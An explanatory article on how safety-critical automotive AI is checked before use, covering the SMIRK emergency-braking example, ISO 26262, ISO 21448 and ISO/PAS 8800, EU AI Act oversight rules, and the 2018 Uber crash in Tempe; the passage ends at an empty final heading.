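# Validating automotive AI before use: human validation, correctness proofs and the admission of retrained parameters

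## Trained driving functions and the check before use

Automotive AI is software in road vehicles whose behaviour is at least partly learned from data rather than programmed by hand. Carmakers use it to read traffic signs, to keep a car in its lane and, in driverless taxis, to do all of the driving. Some of these functions are safety-critical, meaning that a failure can injure or kill. People cannot correct each output of such a function while the car is moving, so developers and authorities try to establish beforehand that it is fit for the road.

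Automatic emergency braking is one of the simpler examples. UN Regulation 152, whose text MarkLines reproduces, defines it as a system that detects an imminent forward collision and activates the brakes to avoid or soften the crash. CLEPA, the European parts suppliers' association, lists it among the practical uses of AI in vehicles in its 2020 position paper, *Artificial Intelligence*. Manufacturers seldom publish how their systems work internally, but Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, released a complete system for pedestrians, called SMIRK, with its code, training data and safety documents. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its developers warn against ever putting it in a real car, but it is detailed enough to follow from end to end.

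### From camera image to brake command

SMIRK has a radar and one forward-facing camera. When the radar detects an object ahead, ordinary code calculates the time to collision, which is roughly the distance divided by the closing speed. If the result is under four seconds, the code fetches the latest camera image. A car travelling at 70 km/h towards a person standing still is about 78 metres away at four seconds to collision.

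The image then goes into a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations in layers. Each unit in a layer takes numbers x₁, x₂ and so on from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The weights w and the constants b are the network's parameters. The first layer takes pixel values as inputs, and the last layer's outputs describe rectangles on the image, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. SMIRK uses YOLOv5s, a widely available detection network with 191 layers and about 7.5 million parameters. YOLOv5s divides the image into a grid, computes candidate rectangles for each cell and discards duplicates. SMIRK counts a rectangle as a pedestrian if its score is at least 0.448.

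SMIRK checks each detection before applying the brakes. Another network, the anomaly detector, compresses the image by about 97% and tries to rebuild it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike anything in the training data, and SMIRK then rejects the detection. Handwritten rules also check that the detection is plausible, for instance that the pedestrian is not in mid-air. If the combined confidence is high enough, the last component signals the brakes, which this first version always applies at full force.

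Engineers usually divide such a chain into perception, planning and control. Perception turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, planning chooses what the car should do, and control carries out that choice through the steering, brakes and accelerator. In SMIRK, the trained networks belong to perception, and planning only decides whether to brake. An automated car has a much larger planning task, since it must also predict what other road users will do and choose a path among them. In CLEPA's industry survey, machine learning appeared in both perception and planning, but not in brake actuation.

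### How training sets the parameters

SMIRK's detector began without pre-trained weights, so its scores meant nothing until it was trained. For training, Borg and colleagues scripted 4,928 simulated scenes using eight human figures that walked or ran at various speeds, angles and distances, plus 100 scenes with plain shapes such as cones and cubes. The simulator recorded the figure's exact position in each image, which served as the correct answer.

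Training compares the network's output with that answer and measures the error with a cost function. SMIRK's is the binary cross-entropy, which for a single score p is

cost = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

where y is 1 if a pedestrian is there and 0 if not. With a pedestrian present, a score of 0.9 costs about 0.11 and a score of 0.1 costs about 2.3, so confident mistakes weigh heavily. The training program then calculates, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the cost, and moves each one a small step in the direction that lowers it. SMIRK's training did this with eight images at a time and went through its training images ten times. The outcome is a file of about 14 megabytes.

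Training produced all 7.5 million values in that file, but people chose the data, the network's layout, the cost function and the threshold of 0.448. The team set the threshold by running the trained network on 27,843 images held back from training and looking for a value that kept false detections below one per thousand images. A higher threshold would reduce braking for things that are not people, but the system would also miss more people. The threshold is one of the more consequential numbers in the system, and it is at least a visible human compromise.

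### Why reading the code explains little

SMIRK's code does not define what a pedestrian is. The closest thing to a definition is the narrow set of training images. The development images contained three human figures: a man in casual clothes, a woman in business-casual clothes and a man in business dress. The team reserved figures of a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker for the final test. Whether the detector would respond to a child therefore depended on how well patterns learned from three adults generalized, which no one could determine by reading the code.

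Reviewers of ordinary software can look up the rules it follows. They can find the line with the four-second limit, ask where the number came from and check it against braking distances. They can also dispute a written policy, such as SMIRK's rule that an object the anomaly detector has rejected once stays rejected, whatever later images contain. That rule suits a test world with a single object in each scene, but anyone who reads it can see that one wrong rejection of a real person would prevent the system from ever braking for that person. Reviewers cannot check a single network weight in this way, such as a value of 0.031 in the ninetieth layer, because it contributes to the scores of countless images and corresponds to no requirement.

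The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental think tank, says in *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) that a trained observer can usually understand a conventional algorithm from its code, whereas even the designer of a deep network may be unable to explain a particular output despite full access to the code. The suppliers' association CLEPA disputes that this problem is special to AI. It argues that modern vehicle software runs to millions of handwritten lines, and that engineers establish that it works by testing it, without necessarily reading the source. CLEPA is right that nobody understands such programs in full, but a reviewer can still trace a suspicious behaviour to the handwritten lines that cause it and correct them. This is mostly not possible with a neural network, though reviewers can still read the material around it, above all its requirements and data.

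### Driver assistance and automated driving

Emergency braking is driver assistance, because a person drives and the system intervenes only briefly. The British Standards Institution (BSI) vocabulary *Connected and automated mobility* (2023) defines an automated driving system (ADS) as one that can perform the entire real-time task of driving on a sustained basis, even if only on certain roads or in certain weather. The engineering body SAE International grades automation by levels, and ADS covers levels 3 to 5. Borg and colleagues label SMIRK as level 1, which fits poorly with BSI's wording. BSI reserves levels 1 to 5 for systems that do part or all of the driving continuously, and a single burst of braking is not continuous.

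The first global rules for ADS, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026, do not cover assisted systems, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Regulation 152 sets separate rules for emergency braking in passenger cars.

A driver can compensate for some failures of an assistance system, but not all of them. CLEPA argued that low levels of driving automation should escape the strictest AI requirements because the driver always keeps primary control. SMIRK's hazard analysis supports this only in part. If the system misses a pedestrian, an attentive driver can still brake, but if it brakes hard for a pedestrian who is not there, the driver has no chance to counteract it. The analysis rates that failure as potentially fatal too.

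### What the check consists of

Any check needs something to check against. A specification is an exact statement of what a function must do, and under which conditions. SMIRK's begins with a single sentence, which requires emergency braking if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team then broke the sentence into measurable targets for the detector:

- 93% accuracy for pedestrians within 80 metres
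- no more than 7% of pedestrians missed within 50 metres
- a position within 50 centimetres of the true one
- in 99% of runs of five consecutive images, no pedestrian missed in more than one of the five

The target for runs of images exists because misses are not independent. Consecutive images are nearly identical, so whatever hides a person from the detector in one image is likely to do so in the next. If misses were independent, a 7% miss rate would produce five in a row less than twice in a million runs.

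The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a function is meant to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) mentions environment, geography, time of day and the presence or absence of certain traffic. SMIRK's ODD covers only single-lane country roads in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Borg and colleagues kept it small so that they could finish a full set of safety documents.

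Verification means showing that the system meets its specification. For SMIRK, engineers from a company not involved in developing the detector ran it on images the developers had never used. The plan also called for testing the whole system in simulated encounters. Six variables, such as the pedestrian's speed and crossing angle, gave 2,430 combinations. The team selected 25 scenarios that together include every pairing of values.

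Validation means showing that the system and its specification are adequate for actual use. SMIRK's requirements cover only upright pedestrians, so a version that ignored a person lying on the road could pass verification. The simulator's catalogue contained no girls or female road workers, and the data requirements followed the catalogue. Only someone who compares the specification with actual roads will notice either gap. ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, makes a similar distinction. Its verification step tests hazardous situations that developers already know about, and its validation step looks for unknown ones.

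"Validation" has a looser meaning in everyday usage and in some industry texts. CLEPA describes the "validation" of complex systems through unit, coverage, load and integration tests, most of which are verification in the sense above. Machine-learning engineers also use the term "validation dataset" for the data on which they check a network while still developing it. The 27,843 images used to set SMIRK's threshold were a dataset of this kind, and good results on them do not validate the braking system.

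Developers gather the results in a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes this as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to market. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, calls it an assurance argument. For SMIRK, a claim might be that the detector recognises pedestrians throughout the ODD. The test results are the evidence, and the developers have to explain in the argument why the test images represent the ODD well enough. The method the team followed required 34 separate documents and other items, even for one component in ideal weather.

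Type approval is an authority's certification that a vehicle type meets the rules before anyone sells it. The European Union uses this system, while in some other countries manufacturers certify their own compliance. The relevant rules for emergency braking concern what the car does, regardless of whether a neural network or a handwritten program detects the pedestrian. A proposed amendment to Regulation 152, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026), refers to a braking demand of at least 5.0 m/s² and a warning at least 0.8 seconds before braking, where there is time for one. At that deceleration, a car travelling at 70 km/h needs about 38 metres to stop.

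All of these checks apply most directly to a frozen model, one whose parameters do not change after it has passed them and gone into use. SMIRK's 14-megabyte file is frozen in this sense, so the network that runs has exactly the same parameters as the one the testers examined.

### Human judgement, proof and changing parameters

In direct human validation, people judge whether a function is fit for use by examining its design, data, tests and behaviour. SMIRK's developers held one formal inspection of the requirements and another of the data specification. Reviewers from several organisations read each document alone, then met to compare their findings. The requirements inspection led to two additions: detection must not depend on a pedestrian's size, and it must not depend on their appearance. No test could have revealed that these requirements were missing, because the system could not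 violate requirements it did not yet have.

A correctness proof treats the network as a mathematical function and shows that it has a stated property for every input in a stated range. One such property might be that, for a given image of a pedestrian, changing the brightness of any pixels by up to 1% never lowers the score below 0.448. A proof would cover all such changes, which are too many to test because SMIRK's images have 360,960 pixels. But someone must first write the property in mathematics, and no one has a formula for "all pedestrians". Borg and colleagues relied on testing, which they considered substantially more mature for networks of this kind.

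Both methods evaluate one particular set of parameters. Suppose a manufacturer collects images of pedestrians that its cars missed, retrains the detector and sends the new parameters to cars already on the road. The network's layout and code are the same, but its score on any image may have changed, including scores that used to be right. Someone then has to decide whether the new parameters may control a car, a decision known as admission, and how much of the old evidence still counts towards it. The ITF also describes vehicle software that reconfigures itself from the data it gathers while driving, which is online learning. An approval given at the factory would then apply only to an earlier version of the software.

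## Why a safety-critical function must be shown correct before it drives

Developers release most consumer software with mistakes in it and correct them as users complain. The case for treating a braking or steering function differently has three premises: a failure can kill, the function decides too fast for a person to review each decision, and a software fault is present in every car that runs the software. If these hold, a developer who waits for mistakes to show up is waiting for injuries, possibly in many places at once, so assurance that the function is correct has to come before use. The premises are mostly sound, but their limits affect how much assurance anyone can reasonably demand.

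### Speed, copies and rare failures

Hardly anyone disputes that a failure can kill. Even CLEPA, which opposed burdensome rules, proposed that EU law treat an AI application as high-risk if it can cause injury or death.

At 130 km/h a car covers about 36 metres a second. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to notice a wrong decision and reach the brake travels 54 metres before the car begins to slow, and at a deceleration of 5.0 m/s² the car needs another 130 metres to stop. Approving each decision in advance is no easier, since a network that receives ten camera images a second processes 36,000 an hour. Some decisions do leave time for approval. For example, a system can propose a lane change several seconds ahead and wait for the driver to agree. But detection, braking and evasive steering happen too fast for a person to check, and wrong decisions there are also the most likely to kill.

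The effect of copying a function into many cars is hard to see from one car. Suppose the function fails dangerously once in a million hours. An owner who drives an hour a day would wait about 2,700 years, on average, for the first failure, but a fleet of a million such cars would average one failure a day. The ITF cites one death per 74 million miles driven in the United States, or about one per 2.5 million hours at an average of 30 mph. If every failure killed someone, the fleet would cause about two and a half times as many deaths per hour driven as American drivers do. Most failures would probably do less harm, but the rate is still not negligible.

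Averages also don't show whether crashes are spread out or clustered. The ITF warns that a software update or a change in the driving environment may cause a cluster of "common cause" crashes, which nobody would predict if they assumed that failures were random and independent. A detector that fails only when low sun reflects off a wet road might cause no trouble for months and then fail in dozens of cars on the same afternoon. The total number of crashes that year could be the same as before, but the developer would have no time to react between the first crash and the last.

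Copying also helps with repairs, because a manufacturer can send one correction to the whole fleet, while the lesson a driver learns from a near miss doesn't reach other drivers. But the correction comes after the first harm, and the corrected software is itself a new version that could be wrong in every car.

A more serious objection is that checking causes delay. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, testified to the US Senate that 36,560 people died on American highways in 2018, and it linked the large majority of those deaths to human error. If an automated system is safer than human drivers, each month spent checking it leads to deaths it could have prevented. CLEPA makes a version of this argument when it warns that unnecessary barriers would slow progress towards the EU's goal of eliminating road casualties. But this argument holds only if the system is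 safer, and the check is how anyone would find that out. The ITF also points out that known measures such as speed management may save lives sooner or more cheaply. The harm from delay is a good reason to keep the check quick and proportionate rather than to skip it.

### Oversight in advance and the EU AI Act

CLEPA published its position in December 2020, before the European Commission had proposed the AI Act. In a White Paper earlier that year, the Commission had called for human oversight of high-risk AI. CLEPA accepted the principle but argued that nobody can oversee every decision of an automated vehicle, because the vehicle makes most of them in real time. CLEPA therefore proposed that oversight be "an ex-ante verification of the logic of the decision-making". During conformity assessment, authorities would judge the vehicle's behaviour against formal rules, such as keeping a safe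 distance and driving cautiously where its view is blocked.

This follows from the premise about speed, but CLEPA was not prepared to offer as much as the word "logic" implies. Elsewhere in the same paper it opposed mandatory disclosure of an algorithm's details, and argued that robust certification tests reduce the need to explain why a system made a decision, as long as the decision was right. Such tests examine behaviour in selected situations, so they reveal the logic only as far as those situations represent all the others. CLEPA also has an interest in the matter, since it speaks for more than 3,000 suppliers who would bear much of the cost of a deeper inspection. For functions trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for success, it recommended monitoring in use as well as the check before use, to make sure that performance does not decline over the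 vehicle's lifetime.

The AI Act takes a different approach to high-risk systems in general. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as of July 2026, requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Oversight is meant particularly for risks that remain after the developer has met the Act's other requirements, including quality criteria for training and test data, so it supplements prior assurance rather than replacing it.

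A carmaker does not have to comply with Article 14 directly. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 2*, from the non-profit's online edition of the Act, gives the scope rule as amended in 2026. Only a handful of articles apply to products under the laws in Section B of the Act's first annex, which include EU vehicle approval law, and Article 14 is not among them. But Article 14 is one of the Act's high-risk requirements, which the Commission must take into account when it adopts certain further rules on AI safety components under two vehicle laws. The European Commission's *Article 107* creates this duty for the type-approval regulation, and its *Article 109* does so for the General Safety Regulation.

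According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113*, the articles that amend the vehicle laws have applied since 27 July 2026, while the high-risk requirements for AI in regulated products apply only from 2 August 2028. So in late 2026 the duty rests on the Commission as a rule-maker. The loose wording "taken into account" probably allows vehicle rules that rely mainly on verification in advance, as CLEPA wanted, but it does not commit the Commission to that approach.

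The 2026 amendments also changed which functions count as safety components. The new definition, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers components whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. It excludes software used solely for convenience or performance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Emergency braking qualifies on both grounds. Adaptive cruise control, which may be sold purely as a comfort feature, would still qualify if a failure could cause a crash. The recitals in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) add that an AI system does not fulfil a safety function merely because it is part of a regulated product, so a program that selects music is not a safety component.

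### Whether a supervising driver can replace the check

Having a person at the wheel who can take over may not be a substitute for checking the software thoroughly beforehand. Uber's test programme in Tempe, Arizona, depended on such a person. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official NTSB report, describes how a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman on the evening of 18 March 2018 as she crossed the street with a bicycle, away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lighting, and an operator was in the driver's seat.

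The sequence of events comes from Smart Cities Dive, a trade news site, and *Blind Spot*, a DeepLearning.AI article. The distances below assume a constant 40 mph, the car's speed 1.2 seconds before impact.

| Time before impact | Distance | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 100 m | The system detects the woman |
| 1.5 s | 27 m | It plans to steer around her as a stationary obstacle |
| 1.2 s | 21 m | It recognises an emergency and begins to slow gradually |
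| 0.2 s | 4 m | It alerts the operator |

Between the first two events, the system kept reclassifying what it had detected. Each new label reset its tracking, so it never determined that the pedestrian was moving into the car's path. It also made no allowance for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. When it finally detected the danger, it could not brake hard because Uber's developers had disabled the emergency manoeuvres, which were known to be erratic.

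From 40 mph, a car braking at 5.0 m/s² stops in about 32 metres, so braking at the first detection would have left plenty of room. A driver who needed 1.5 seconds to react would have stopped within 59 metres, which was also enough if she had seen the woman that early. Supervision could have worked only if the operator was already watching the road, because the alert came too late for anyone to act on it.

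The operator was watching a video on a mobile device, according to Fortune (2019), and the NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. She had been operating the car for about 19 minutes. With the emergency braking disabled, she was the main protection against a collision. Uber had weakened that protection less than five months earlier by cutting its crews from two people to one, although Cruise, a competitor, used two. The unit that ran the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan.

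One crash cannot show how often supervisors fail, but this operator's job was to watch the road, and it is hard to expect more of an owner who bought the system to drive less. More reliable software may make supervision harder. If a system makes one dangerous mistake in a thousand hours, someone who drives an hour a day has to stay alert for nearly three years to catch it. The underlying tendency to rely too much on a system's output is called automation bias. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it, but awareness does not make them react faster.

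A check in advance might well have found the fault. Reviewers who compared the software's requirements with an ordinary street would have had good reason to ask about people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the woman and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is the company's own account of a crash it already knew about, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians, but it does suggest that the technology could have done this task.

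Supervisors remain necessary during development, because nobody can gather evidence from real roads without first driving an unproven system on them. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act let EU member states permit such tests for vehicles under a new Article 60a, but only if the developer has agreed a testing plan with the competent authority. During these tests, a supervisor limits the risk of collecting the evidence. Once the car is in ordinary use, a supervisor can at most catch some of the mistakes that the check missed.

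### A failure target made for hardware

Car engineers already have a demanding standard, ISO 26262, for functions whose failure can kill. It covers functional safety, which *ISO 26262-Compliant Safety Analysis Methods* explains as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Under the standard, engineers assign each safety requirement an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. The level depends partly on how well a driver could control the situation if the function failed, so removing the driver tends to raise it.

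For hardware the standard has a numerical target. Texas Instruments (2020), a chip maker, lists the limit at ASIL D as 10 FIT, or ten failures per billion hours of operation:

10 FIT = 10 / 10⁹ hours = 10⁻⁸ per hour

*Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF)* (2018) describes the figure as the average probability of failure per hour over the operational lifetime. At the limit, a million cars each driving an hour a day would have one such failure about every hundred days. The chips themselves need not be that reliable. For single faults, ASIL D requires at least 99% of the hardware's failure rate to be harmless or covered by a safety mechanism. If the components fail at 500 FIT in total, that leaves about 5 FIT of dangerous single faults, which is within the limit.

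The 10 FIT target covers random hardware failures, such as a transistor wearing out, so it does not apply to errors made by a pedestrian detector's network. Random hardware failures follow a probability distribution over time, and engineers can estimate their rate from data on similar parts. But a frozen network that misses a person in a particular image will miss that person every time it receives the same image, no matter how long it has been in use. ISO 26262 calls failures with a fixed cause systematic, and only a change to the design or to the way people make or operate the product can remove them.

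A network's hourly error rate depends on the roads, people and weather it encounters, so any hourly figure applies only to a particular mix of them. A detector that cannot recognise people in wheelchairs may make no errors on motorways but many outside a hospital. Accuracy per image cannot replace the hourly rate, because a single missed image seldom matters. At ten images a second, 10 FIT would allow one harmful error in 3.6 trillion images, while SMIRK's specification allows the detector to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. To convert one figure into the other, engineers would have to know how misses cluster.

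Running a function on two chips protects against random hardware failures. If each chip has a one in ten thousand chance of failing during an hour, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in a hundred million. But running the same network on both chips does not protect against the network's own mistakes, because both copies receive the same image and miss the same person.

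ISO 26262 does not set a failure rate for ordinary software either. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, summarise its approach as a principle that sufficiently rigorous development reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level. The standard lists 83 software methods, including coding guidelines, inspections and ways of deriving tests from requirements, and recommends them more strongly at higher ASILs. Its authors assumed that developers have a complete specification and that people can read the implementation. Salay and Czarnecki calculated how many of the recommended methods would still apply without one or the other, giving strongly recommended methods twice the weight:

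| Situation | Verification methods left | Testing methods left |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but a readable implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but an unreadable implementation | 26% | 97% |

A pedestrian detector usually has both problems, so at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods still apply to it. Salay and Czarnecki argue that the training images cannot serve as the specification, because a specification covers every input, including ones nobody has collected, whereas a training set is a limited list of examples. Dangerous situations are often rare in that set, and the roads may change after it is collected. Their analysis dates from 2018, and ISO/PAS 8800 now addresses AI in vehicles specifically, but the analysis remains a good explanation of why a carmaker cannot rely on compliance with the older software rules to cover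 a trained network.

### Harm when nothing has broken

The Tempe crash shows another gap in ISO 26262. No account of the crash mentions a broken sensor or a failed computer. The system detected the woman in good time but handled the detection badly because of how its developers had designed it. The BSI edition of ISO 26262's hardware part states that the standard does not address the nominal performance of electronic systems, meaning how well they do their job when working normally. A carmaker could therefore meet every hardware target with a camera system that is not good enough at recognising people.

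ISO 21448 was written for this kind of harm. Its subject is the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which, as Salay and Czarnecki describe it, covers the performance limits of sensors and algorithms, including trained algorithms, as well as misuse that developers could have foreseen. The Tempe crash involved both. The software could not handle a person pushing a bicycle across the road, and the operator looked away, which is highly foreseeable misuse of an automated car.

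The change affects what developers have to show. They can look for possible hardware faults by listing the components and asking how each might fail. For performance limits, they have to find the situations in which a working system does the wrong thing, and they have no parts list to check whether they have found them all. Salay and Czarnecki also noted that the draft of ISO 21448 available in 2018 dealt with these limits through hazard analysis and tests of the whole vehicle. It had no equivalent of ISO 26262's detailed requirements for developing software.

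The boundary between the standards is not always clear for a trained function. A mistyped distance limit is a software fault, but if a network misses a child because the training images contained too few children, one engineer may call that a fault in the data and another a limit of the method. The danger to the child is the same, so a safety case has to cover the event whichever standard the developers assign it to.

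### Guarantee or absence of unreasonable risk

ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, which allows for some risk and leaves people to decide how much is reasonable. This is a more careful standard than guaranteed safety, which people who argue for prior assurance often demand. The ITF comes close to demanding it when it writes that approval is difficult to justify if safety is not guaranteed, whatever the other benefits. A few pages later, it says that excluding all safety risks in advance is impossible, because roads are too complex and the people on them too free in what they do. Taken literally, the two statements together would rule out both automated vehicles and ordinary cars.

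Licensing does not guarantee that a human driver is safe. As the ITF describes it, licensing checks that a person is physically fit to drive, knows the rules and can handle a vehicle in a practical test. The authority then trusts that the person is safe enough. This comparison supports accepting less than certainty from software, but only up to a point. A bad driver endangers the people near one car and is answerable for it, and a court can take the licence away. The same weakness in a driving system is present in every car that runs it, and the passengers are not responsible for how the car drives.

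A common proposal is to accept an automated system if it is at least as safe as a human driver. The ITF, drawing on work by Philip Koopman and William Widen, finds this much harder to apply than it sounds. Automated cars are mostly new, well maintained and confined to selected areas, while the human record includes old cars, drunk drivers and bad weather. Casualty totals also don't show who gets hurt. A system that halved road deaths but left children as most of the remaining victims would meet the target but probably still be unacceptable to the public. The ITF concludes that uncertainty about the human baseline is a reason to set the bar higher for automated vehicles. That seems right for a system whose faults affect a whole fleet, though it leaves open how much higher the bar should be.

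A correctness proof guarantees that a function has the property stated in the proof, but only for the inputs it covers, and provided that the proof contains no mistake and the car's computer carries out the same calculation. For the car as a whole, someone still has to review the evidence, decide whether the remaining risk is reasonable and take responsibility for that decision.

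## Direct human validation

The decision to allow a safety-critical function on the road depends on many smaller human decisions. People decide which hazards matter and how often each may occur. They write the corresponding requirements, choose the training and test data, and decide how good a test result must be. When the function fails a test, someone decides whether to repair it, restrict it or accept the failure. Finally, people judge whether the evidence in the safety case supports its claims and decide whether to release the function.

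### Developers, assessors, authorities and test drivers

Developers make most of these decisions first. They write the requirements, train the network, run the tests and assemble the safety case. They know the system better than anyone else, but they have deadlines and are somewhat attached to their own design.

An independent assessor who did none of this work reads the safety case, questions its assumptions and may ask for more tests. ISO 26262 requires more independence as the risk rises. At ASIL D, the assessor must not share management, resources or release authority with the department that built the product, although both may belong to the same company.

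The approval authority decides whether the law allows the vehicle on the road. It can attach conditions or withdraw its permission, but it usually depends on evidence the manufacturer has produced.

Test drivers supervise the car during trials and take over when it is about to make a mistake. A takeover can prevent a crash, but then nobody sees what would have happened without it. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) describes how developers analyse such incidents afterwards to estimate whether the car would have crashed on its own. The failure count from a supervised trial therefore depends partly on these estimates.

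Suppose a detector works poorly in fog. A test driver may be the first to notice. The developers then measure how thick the fog has to be to impair detection, and the assessor checks the measurement and perhaps asks about spray from lorries, which looks similar. The manufacturer decides whether to release the function for clear weather only, and the authority decides whether to permit that.

### A stop-sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800

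ISO/PAS 8800 sets out a life cycle for AI in road vehicles, from the first requirements to operation. In the BSI guide *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) takes a traffic-sign detector for British roads through one round of this life cycle. The guide excludes hardware faults and covers only mistakes the network makes while everything is working normally.

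The engineers begin with the whole vehicle and decide how many stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles. To turn that into a target for the network, they estimate how many stop signs a car meets in that distance, in how many camera images each sign appears, and how much room the car needs to stop comfortably on a bad road. They arrive at three safety requirements (SR):

- SR1: detect stop signs on the planned path, in the correct location, in 95% of images taken within 80 metres of the sign
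- SR2: where there is no stop sign, the network "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame"
- SR3: place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position

A reviewer needs to examine the wording of SR2, which could mean either that at least 99% of such images must be free of false detections, or only that no false detection may have a confidence above 99%. Under the first reading, a detector that receives ten images a second could report a non-existent sign 360 times an hour and still comply. That may be tolerable, because a separate component decides whether to brake, and it can wait for several images to agree or compare the result with the car's GPS position. But a developer and a tester who read SR2 differently could both report success while working to different requirements.

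Next, the engineers restate the requirements as something they can measure on a set of images. The first machine-learning requirement (MLR1) is a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector reports. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall at the cost of precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of one against the other, so a perfect detector scores 1. A report counts as correct only if its rectangle overlaps the true one well enough, which engineers measure as the intersection over union (IoU):

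IoU = area that both rectangles cover / area that at least one of them covers

Hawkins points out that someone has to justify the limit of 0.90 by showing that it satisfies all three safety requirements. A detector could meet the limit and still fail one of them. Suppose it finds 90% of stop signs, never reports a false one and cannot find the remaining 10% at any threshold. Its average precision is 0.90, so it meets MLR1, but on images taken within 80 metres it would fail SR1, which requires 95%. The engineers would have to raise the limit or add a separate requirement for recall.

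The second requirement (MLR2) applies the same score across a range of conditions. There are four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, damage to the sign and objects hiding it, which makes 1,728 combinations. Hawkins simplified the list for the example, and it does not include snow. A real team would have to notice that snow was missing.

#### Data, training and verification

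Five data requirements (DR) follow from these. The images must resemble those from the car's camera (DR1) and show only signs that exist on UK roads (DR2). Each labelled rectangle must enclose the whole sign, including any hidden part (DR3). All types of sign must appear equally often (DR4), and the images must include each viable combination of the listed conditions (DR5).

The team in the example has about 52,000 images showing 43 types of sign, and it sets aside 20% of each type for internal testing. The images come from Germany, so the team makes several compromises to meet the requirements. They were taken with a different camera, which the team accepts because it has the same resolution and comparable performance. The team also removes signs that do not apply in the UK. This satisfies DR2 as written, but the dataset still lacks British signs that are not found on German roads.

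Some wildlife warnings are too rare, so the team merges them into a single type. This balances the data by changing the categories, whereas DR4 requires equal numbers of each sign in the British regulations. Merging them is sensible if the car responds to a deer and a wild horse in the same way, but someone has to argue that it does. Heavy rain is also too rare, so the team adds artificial weather to existing images, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for rain and glare. People check a random sample of the AI's results. Even so, covering every sign in every combination of conditions just once would take about 74,000 images. Ruling out impossible combinations reduces that number, but coverage is probably still sparse.

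The team starts training from an autonomous truck's network and produces many candidates. It discards those that fail MLR1 or MLR2 and looks among the rest for a Pareto-optimal one, meaning that no other candidate makes fewer mistakes of one kind without making more of another. Several candidates can qualify, so the engineers weigh missing a stop sign in one image against detecting one that isn't there, and record the reasons for their choice in a development log.

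People who took no part in development create the verification images. The images include the extremes of each condition and combinations that experts consider hard for human drivers, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in poor light. Fog is the main concern with this car's camera, and the detector is meant to do no worse in it than a competent human driver. The engineers use DeepCert, a tool that combines testing with formal verification, to add increasing amounts of artificial haze to the images. The selected model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

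That number means little until someone establishes what a haze level of 0.5 looks like on a road and how well a competent driver can see a stop sign through it. If British fog gets thicker than that, the engineers have to report the limit to the designers of the rest of the vehicle, who can then restrict driving in fog.

At each stage, the team adds a piece to the assurance argument and cites the documents that support it. ISO/PAS 8800 also requires the detector to be validated once it is part of the vehicle. Hawkins's example covers only the detector, so it cannot show whether 95% of images is enough for the car to stop at the line.

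### Where the life cycle needs a person

Much of this work is laborious, and AI tools could do some of it. In *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) investigated which parts. They interviewed twelve industry professionals and researchers, drafted ratings for five clauses of ISO/PAS 8800, and revised the ratings after longer interviews with six more.

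| Task | Clause | How much AI helps | Feasible automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the life cycle | 7 | High | Medium |
| Safety argument | 8 | High | Medium |
| Requirements | 9 | Medium | Low |
| Data | 11 | High | High |
| Verification | 12 | Medium | High |
| Validation | 12 | Medium | Medium |

All five clauses need a person actively involved in the work. The interviews also supported a looser arrangement, in which a person monitors the tool and steps in when necessary, but only for repetitive data tasks such as labelling. Verification is easier to automate than validation because it compares results with criteria that are already written down. Writing those criteria received the lowest rating for automation.

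The interviewees wanted to keep a person involved mainly for accountability, since the law has no means of holding an AI system responsible. Most would still want one if the tool worked as well as their best colleague. Better tools may therefore raise the automation ratings without removing the demand for someone accountable for the result.

The ratings are the opinions of a small group, and nobody has tested them in a real development process. The high rating for data needs qualifying because, although a tool can draw rectangles around signs, the difficult part of the data stage in Hawkins's example was deciding whether German images were adequate. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld found that few organisations had a formal process for following ISO/PAS 8800, so for now BSI's example is closer to a recommendation than to a description of common practice.

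### What failure-free miles show

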